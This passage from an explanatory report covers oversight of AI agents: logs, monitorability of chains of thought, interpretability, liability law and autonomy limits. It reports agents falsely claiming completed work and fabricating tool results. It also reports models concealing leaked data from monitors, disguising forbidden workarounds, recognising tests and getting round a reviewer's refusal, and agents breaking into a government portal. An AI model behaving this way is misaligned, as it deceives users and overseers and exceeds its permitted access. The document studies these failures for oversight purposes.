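Storing text is fairly cheap. If each of the shop's 1,000 daily claims produced as much text as the question about presidents, the shop would store 7.23 million words a day, or roughly 16 gigabytes a year. Photos, screen recordings and repeated copies of the model's input would add much more.

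Reading all the logs would cost far more than storing them. At 250 words a minute, one such log takes 29 minutes to read, so reading each day's logs would take about 60 full-time employees. The shop would have to either read only the logs for complaints and a random sample of other claims, or use another model to search the logs, as METR did, and accept that the model will make some errors.

A thorough record is also a privacy risk. The refund log would contain names, addresses, photos of people's homes and details of earlier complaints, and an attacker could steal them all at once. The shop could hide details that investigators rarely need, restrict access and delete records after a set period. But a record deleted after 30 days can't help a customer who complains after 60, and hiding the order date would remove the most important evidence in this case.

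Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain of codes. The shop can still delete personal details without changing the log if it stores them separately and logs only a hash of them. However, someone could recover a phone number from a plain hash by trying every possible number, so the shop would also have to hash the details together with a random value and delete that value along with them.

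### Do agents report their own work accurately?

Most users read the agent's closing message rather than the record of its actions, and that message can be false. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under pressure, gives several examples. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up an email account, but it ran out of allowed requests and deleted nothing. It then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into login and connection errors while trying to return an online purchase, and made up tool results and return numbers as evidence that it had succeeded.

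Omissions can be harder to notice. In a music task from the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs the user wanted but abandoned the requested removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and described only the additions. Its description was true, so a user could detect the problem only by comparing the description with the original request.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents and found that all of them sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they hadn't. Ordinary obstacles in the agents' environment were enough to cause this, without encouragement from an attacker or user.

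*DecepEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks in cyber security, programming and aviation safety, and found that in all three areas they gave misleading reports more often under pressure than under neutral conditions. In one programming task, researchers urged the agent to report its progress and warned that admitting the code was unmodified would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood the defect in the code but used limited test results to overstate how much it had finished.

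The word "deception" implies an intention that these tests can't establish. But in many of the *DecepEval* cases, the agent had correctly described the problem earlier in the same run, so ignorance doesn't explain the false report. Whether or not the agent intends to deceive, an employer who asks it for urgent progress reports may get less reliable ones.

Newer models appear to report their work more accurately. OpenAI tested its models on programming tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't show how often either model misleads users in everyday work, and OpenAI removed its standard instructions against such behaviour for the tests. Further progress isn't guaranteed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which efforts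 to improve models' reasoning made them more likely to invent information about tools.

Software can catch many false reports by checking them against the action record. The shop could hold back any email that promises a refund until the payment system confirms the payment. Checking that an agent has mentioned everything it left undone is harder, because the software would have to compare the report with what the user wanted.

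### Why a model's explanation may be wrong

If asked why it refused the claim, the agent might say that the order was more than 30 days old. That answer may be correct, or it may just be the most plausible reason for refusing a refund. A language model writes such an answer the same way it writes any other text, by producing likely words from its input. It doesn't look up a stored record of the calculations that led to the refusal.

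A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, is better evidence because it can affect the action. Each new word becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so a model that writes "the order dates from March" is more likely to refuse. However, much of the model's calculation never appears as text. A note about earlier claims could make a refusal more likely even if the chain of thought never mentioned it.

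In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned using the hint 25% of the time on average, and that of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

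The experiment is convincing because the researchers controlled the hint and knew that it had changed the answer, so a chain of thought that gave other reasons was at best incomplete. But the models could answer many of the questions without much reasoning, and using a hint takes very little. Models need a chain of thought more when they have to work through several steps to finish a task.

The shop could use the same method without relying on the agent's explanation. It would run the claim 20 times as the agent received it, 20 times with the date written as "3 October 2026", and 20 times without the note about earlier claims. None of these runs would send real emails or payments. If the agent refused 19 of the 20 times with the original date and only once with the clear one, the date format would almost certainly be the main cause. If only removing the note made a difference, the agent's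 reference to a 30-day limit would be misleading.

This needs a complete record of the original input and access to the same version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn. It also identifies which input mattered, but not how the model used it. That is probably enough for the customer, because the shop would know whether to correct a date format or to stop the agent from penalising people who have complained before.

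### How much does a chain of thought reveal?

Someone looking for theft or sabotage by an agent needs enough evidence to distinguish misbehaviour from normal work, but not a complete explanation of every decision. Researchers use the term "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought and actions.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One model performs a task, and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests change part of the task, such as by adding a hint, and ask whether the change affected the answer. Others ask which steps the model took, or whether its work has a certain property, such as cheating on a programming test. The score is:

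g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. One that flags every run catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears no honest runs.

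Guan and colleagues found that monitors detected misbehaviour much better with the chain of thought than with actions alone, and that longer chains of thought generally made detection easier. Reasoning text can therefore be useful evidence even when it is incomplete.

OpenAI reports that monitors scored lower on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, whether they saw only the chain of thought or the actions as well. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When researchers compared chains of the same length, most of the gap disappeared for longer chains, though not in every test.

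One remaining problem resembles the refund case. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra. In a programming test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more open about bypassing the rule.

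A model can score higher without being more open. In another test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions. Monitors given only the actions caught Astra more often because it hid the figures badly.

Astra can also control what appears in its chain of thought much better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a mug by a window, and still gave the correct answer.

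OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this change by directly rewarding or penalising what models write in their reasoning. The change coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection in tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do the reasoning for a difficult task while hiding it inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to things the model can do without writing out its steps.

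OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability has decreased and that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it was less likely than Sol to break rules in other tests. In one, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's past work, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

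That comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI used the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. OpenAI doesn't report that the monitor's detection rates differed this much, and tests that depend on actions also favour Astra. After an automated reviewer refused an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. Astra probably misbehaves less, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

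### What reading a model's internal states can add

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity instead of the text it produces. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

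The explanation was false even though the answer was right and the model had no reason to mislead anyone. But the researchers could closely examine only short prompts, and their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of those they tried. A refund claim with a policy, a complaint, a photo and several tool results would be much harder to trace.

Evidence from a model's internals can also help researchers find out what training has done to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered its objective. Those three had access to its internals and training data, while the fourth did not. The result doesn't show how much examining the internals helped, because the training data also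 gave useful clues.

Partly in response to Astra's results, OpenAI is investigating monitors that use a model's internal activity, which could help where the chain of thought is empty. However, these monitors require access to the model's internals, which for most leading models only the developer has. The shop would have to ask the developer to investigate, and a disputed £38 refund is unlikely to justify the work.

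### Do people explain themselves any better?

People also give wrong reasons for their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when asked why, none of them mentioned the position of the stockings. A clerk who refused the kettle claim might say she did so because of the date, when the real reason was that the customer's tone annoyed her.

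Some people conclude that tested behaviour matters more than explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, makes this case for medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. It argues that demanding an explanation could mean giving up a more accurate system. By this reasoning, a shop should prefer an agent that gets 99% of claims right without explaining its decisions to a clerk who gets 95% right and explains each one.

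This is largely persuasive for ordinary refunds, but it depends on tests being a good guide to real use, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. Researchers know about this awareness only because it appeared in the model's written reasoning, so they may lose that warning too if chains of thought become less informative.

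Tests can also miss a bad method that happens to give a good result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. Its answer fell within the accepted range only because that fly happened to be close to the true average, so the agent would have passed. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

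Agents also fail differently from human clerks. A manager can question a clerk, compare her decisions with her colleagues' and learn what she tends to get wrong. If an agent misreads dates, every copy will probably misread them too, so comparing copies is unlikely to reveal the error. But the shop can run the same claim through an agent 60 times with small changes, which wouldn't work with a clerk because she would remember the first attempt. The best evidence about an agent's reasons may therefore come from further tests of the disputed decision.

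### Why showing more is not the same as oversight

Companies often respond to concerns about transparency by showing users more of an agent's process, such as its plan, reasoning and tool calls. Mitchell and colleagues note that Samir Passi, a co-author of their position paper, argued in 2025 that this approach is incompatible with effective oversight. Agents show their processing in whatever form suits the system, and users have to turn it into something they can act on.

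Passi and Singh argue that for oversight to work, people need to know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control it, and step in before it does damage. A log helps with observation, but only if people can interpret it. A scrolling list of tool calls is easy for a developer to provide, but it won't help a user notice that an agent has kept a false result from one of those calls. On a live task, the user also has to find the problem before the agent moves on.

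They recommend showing a few signals that would reveal a serious failure in time to act. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as a fly walks. If they didn't, he could tell without reading any code that something had gone wrong.

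Even a well-chosen signal can miss errors. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks normal, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements.

Passi and Singh base much of their argument on fieldwork in one laboratory, where researchers examined the agents' work after the agents had finished. The examples show how monitoring can fail but not how often, and Passi and Singh don't test whether people catch more errors with selected signals than with full logs. The consequence summaries that Hossain and colleagues added to approval prompts offer some support for selected signals, though the improvement over a full log was uncertain.

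On the refund desk, a useful signal would be the agent's calculation of the order's age next to the one from ordinary software. In the customer's case, a clerk would see 216 days beside 9 and could stop the refusal before the email went out. But the shop would have to anticipate this problem, and no short list of signals will cover every way an agent can go wrong. For the cases the signals miss, the shop would still need the full record, and a member of staff with the time and authority to get the missing parts from the other companies involved.

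## Who is answerable, and what does the law require?

If the shop's agent refused the kettle claim because it misread a date, the simplest view is that the shop is answerable to the customer, as is any organisation that uses an agent to deal with its customers. One well-known ruling supports this view. The law is much less settled when an agent harms someone who never chose to deal with it, such as the owner of a website it breaks into.

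### Why responsibility is hard to place

Several parties each had some control over what the refund agent did.

| Party | What it controls | Its part in the mistake | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and testing the model | The model tends to read dates the American way | It never saw the shop's records |
| Agent platform | The software and tools around the model | The order lookup returned a date without saying which format it used | Its documentation explained the format |
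| Shop | The refund policy, the agent's access and any human checks | It never tested dates and let the agent refuse claims alone | It can't inspect the model |
| Customer using the service | What her complaint says | None, because she gave the right date | She doesn't need one |

Each company's defence is partly true. Any of the three could have prevented the refusal, so asking whose fault caused it doesn't identify just one company. The customer has no contract with the developer or the platform and no access to their records.

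A practical solution is to let her claim from the shop, which can then try to recover the money from its suppliers. This spares her the investigation and gives the shop a reason to test its agent. But it can be hard on a small shop if its suppliers' standard terms limit what they owe.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defect can claim directly against the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as a missed refund.

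### What courts and tribunals have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the request.

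Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

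The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone lost money by reasonably relying on a careless and misleading statement. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another, so trusting the chatbot was reasonable and the airline couldn't blame the customer for over-reliance.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used AI at all, as the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the ruling as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal also didn't say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care. That would matter to a shop whose agent is right 99% of the time and that can show it tested the agent thoroughly.

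In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that employers had made Workday their legal agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. A software supplier may therefore be directly answerable to the people its software screens.

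*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI agent more directly. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser let it shop through their Amazon accounts, and Amazon objected. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a temporary order against Comet, finding that permission from a user probably didn't count as permission from Amazon. An appeals court then put the order on hold. Both American rulings came at an early stage and didn't decide who was right.

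### When the GDPR restricts automated decisions

The main European limit on full autonomy, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, predates today's agents. It applies when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

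The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the article broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German agency that gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA declined to give the details, citing trade secrecy, and added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

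The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank was treated as making a decision. The woman could not demand an explanation from the credit agency, SCHUFA, and the bank could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the agency must therefore comply, not just the lender. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

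An organisation therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having a person sign off an agent's recommendations. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities already require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the CJEU did not define how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it, and its ruling concerned a score passed between companies, not a recommendation to a colleague.

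Britain inherited Article 22 and has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it.

In either version, the third condition excludes most of what agents do. Refusing a £38 refund is probably not significant enough, while refusing a loan or job application usually is. Deleting a company's database isn't a decision about a person, however much damage it does.

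### What counts as an explanation

Where Article 22 does apply, people are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain personal details equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good, although the check had found the opposite.

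The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that if a company claims part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

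Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan after 60 tool calls. Sending the applicant the whole log would not satisfy the CJEU. The bank could instead tell her that it refused because her recorded income was £18,000, and that it would have accepted her at £21,000. The bank can check this by rerunning the application with a different income. If it relies on the model's explanation, which may be wrong, it could break the law unintentionally.

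### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain purposes in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. The Act divides duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act has no separate category for AI agents.

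| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Provider | The system automatically records events that help others trace how it worked and identify risks |
| 13: transparency | Provider | Deployers get instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight and logs |
| 14: human oversight | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it |
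| 86: explanation | Deployer | A person significantly affected by a decision can learn what role the system played and the main reasons for the outcome |

Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because it applies even if a person made the final choice with the system's help. It is narrower in other ways, since it covers only the listed high-risk uses, excludes critical infrastructure, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

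The refund desk would probably not be high-risk, so none of the duties in the table would apply to it. Article 50 would still require the provider to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

The high-risk duties have not taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

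### Do these rules fit agents?

Both laws work best when someone can identify a decision and the system that made it. Suppose a company uses an agent to fill one job with 200 applicants, and the agent takes 40 actions for each applicant, or 8,000 in total. Its 199 rejections are clearly decisions. But one applicant may have lost her chance much earlier, when the agent read a web page about someone else with her name or failed to open her CV.

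The SCHUFA ruling helps her somewhat, because the CJEU refused to treat an influential early step as mere preparation. But that step was a score with a clear meaning, produced by a separate company, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat one of 40 small actions inside an agent the same way. She would also have to suspect that something had gone wrong.

The AI Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its provider intended, which creates a different difficulty. A general office agent becomes a hiring system when a manager asks it to rank applicants. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A single request from the manager could therefore make the employer responsible for logging and oversight features in software it didn't write.

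Human oversight is the easiest duty to meet on paper without meeting it in practice. A bank could send every refusal by its lending agent to a trained officer who can overturn it and stop the agent. Even if the officer approves each refusal in five seconds, the bank still appears to meet most of the requirements of Articles 14 and 26. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

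For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If each reviewer caught errors at that rate, independently of the other, about 75% would get past both.

Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and regulators could interpret this as requiring evidence, such as how many planted errors the officer caught. Writing a fixed catch rate into law has drawbacks, because the right rate depends on the task and a company could plant errors that are easy to spot. But requiring the test and publishing the result would at least reveal an officer who approves everything.

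### Other approaches

American states have concentrated on the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but doesn't make them commission an audit. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

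SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a website and copies some files may well meet neither test.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

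The US standards institute, NIST, is working on voluntary standards for agents, including how an agent should identify itself and prove what it has permission to do. These standards may still have indirect legal force, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care in a case like Moffatt's could compare the company's actions with the published standard.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, deals most directly with the problems of agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before using it, to divide responsibility clearly among developers, deployers and users, and to check whether human oversight is still working. It is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

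### Inquiries into unauthorised actions

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack the same month, and California is suing OpenAI. Members of Congress have proposed a law on reporting dangerous AI behaviour. But as of October, no general US rule required companies to disclose such behaviour when they discovered it, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

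Australia has gone further towards new law, after an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the delay in reporting the breach, using documents released to parliament on 23 November. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, but took another 29 days to email a public inbox for security tips. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that.

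At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome a legal duty to report.

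On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid AI review, though it did not publish the full report. It plans a regulator that could penalise developers for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The bill should reach parliament in 2027, according to Jose's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. For now, the review recommends only that officials consider a reporting duty, and it sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

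A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay that angered the public, but only partly. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have learned of it roughly 26 days sooner. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents.

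It is also unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the breach may or may not have broken Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it broke none, but also that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer crime laws generally apply only to people who meant to gain access without permission, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. OpenAI had developed the model, built the agent, deployed it and set its task, so responsibility did not have to be divided among companies.

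The review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence to deal with this. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it would apply to the developer of a model that engages in harmful conduct if the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, but they would have to show which steps were reasonable, which is harder when another business has deployed the model. If a shop gave its agent far more access than it needed, the developer could argue that limiting that access was the shop's responsibility.

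## How much autonomy should AI systems be given?

The law mostly determines who is liable after an agent does harm. Developers and their customers largely decide how much an agent may do alone, and the advice they get varies widely. Some researchers say nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Anthropic's programming agent, by contrast, already acts without asking by default, with software checking each action.

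### Never build them

Mitchell and colleagues hold the strictest view. They accept semi-autonomous systems but oppose any agent that writes and runs code beyond the limits people have set. Nobody can test that code before release, so someone has to be able to override the agent while it is running. They ask for reliable override systems and new ways to verify that an agent stays within its limits and can't bypass them.

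Mitchell and colleagues also ask whether agency has value in itself that could offset the risk. Philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs, desires and reasons, and AI agents are not known to have such mental states. The researchers therefore see no philosophical benefit that would offset the risk.

A ban on development goes further than this argument supports. An agent in a sealed test environment can't harm anyone outside it, and researchers who want to verify that agents respect their limits need agents to test. A ban also depends on the assumption that a person's veto does more good than harm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that when information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

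### Only low-risk tasks, for now

In the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the six cyber security agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The best reason for this caution is that an organisation that starts with too little autonomy loses some time but can relax its limits later, whereas it may be unable to undo the damage from starting with too much.

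The agencies would expand an agent's access and independence in phases and reduce them after a failure. Several agents would have to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person would also have to approve one with high stakes. Any request to delete logs would be quarantined until a person had reviewed it. The agencies also suggest asking first whether a task needs an agent, because an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the task. For example, a shop that receives hundreds of complaints about cracked kettles might do better to change the packaging than to have an agent handle the complaints.

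The guidance doesn't define "low-risk" precisely or set a test for when methods are mature, so companies could reach very different conclusions about when they are ready. A task's description is also a poor guide to its risk, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work. Limiting an agent's tasks therefore protects an organisation only if it also limits the agent's access.

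In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses but encouraged organisations to keep adopting agents. It said agents could become a "force multiplier" for cyber defenders if used appropriately. Using agents for defence is hard to reconcile with the May advice, because an agent that defends a network needs access to sensitive systems.

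### Autonomy in certified steps

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would let outsiders decide when an agent is ready for more independence. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue it.

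The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would be stored with it, where other developers and their agents could read it. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, though the certifier could approve minor changes quickly.

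The main attraction is that someone other than the seller checks the claim. But the checking could take a lot of tests. Suppose the refund desk's developer wants a certificate that the agent always stops for approval before paying more than £50. If the agent stops in all n tests, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

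After 300 perfect tests, the agent could still fail to stop 1% of the time, and the certifier would need about 3,000 perfect tests to lower the possible failure rate to 0.1%. These figures assume that the tests resemble real claims. A developer that changes its model every few months would have to repeat much of the work after each change.

More seriously, the certificate describes how much a user is involved, not whether the involvement does any good. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask for approval. They also observe that an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Two agents with different certificates could therefore be about equally dangerous.

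### The case for removing the human

All three proposals rely on people to make automated systems safer. Driverless cars are the best evidence that removing the person can make a system even safer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, compared driverless cars run by the company Waymo with human drivers in the same four cities and years. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives a breakdown of the results.

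| Crashes a person would typically report to police | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All | 68% lower |
| With injuries | 81% lower |
| Involving a single vehicle | 85% lower |
| In Phoenix | 76% lower |
| In Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| In San Francisco | 35% lower |
| In Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

These rates imply only about 64 Waymo crashes. Chance alone could put the true overall reduction anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%.

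The researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to police, because companies must report minor incidents that ordinary drivers never would. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. Errors in these judgements are unlikely to reverse the result, because Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, and the researchers would have had to miss more than two-thirds of those.

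The study counts crashes that Waymo's cars were involved in, whoever caused them. It covers one company in the conditions where its cars operated, so it doesn't show that driverless cars in general are safer. The human figure is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful driver would do better than that average.

Waymo's own figures cover more miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the company claims 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, which is close to the IIHS rate for all reportable crashes. Since many crashes injure nobody, Waymo and the IIHS probably use different definitions or human benchmarks. Waymo also claims 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% fewer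 collisions with pedestrians, according to Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents*. The IIHS result is more trustworthy because Waymo didn't produce it, though Waymo supplied the mileage.

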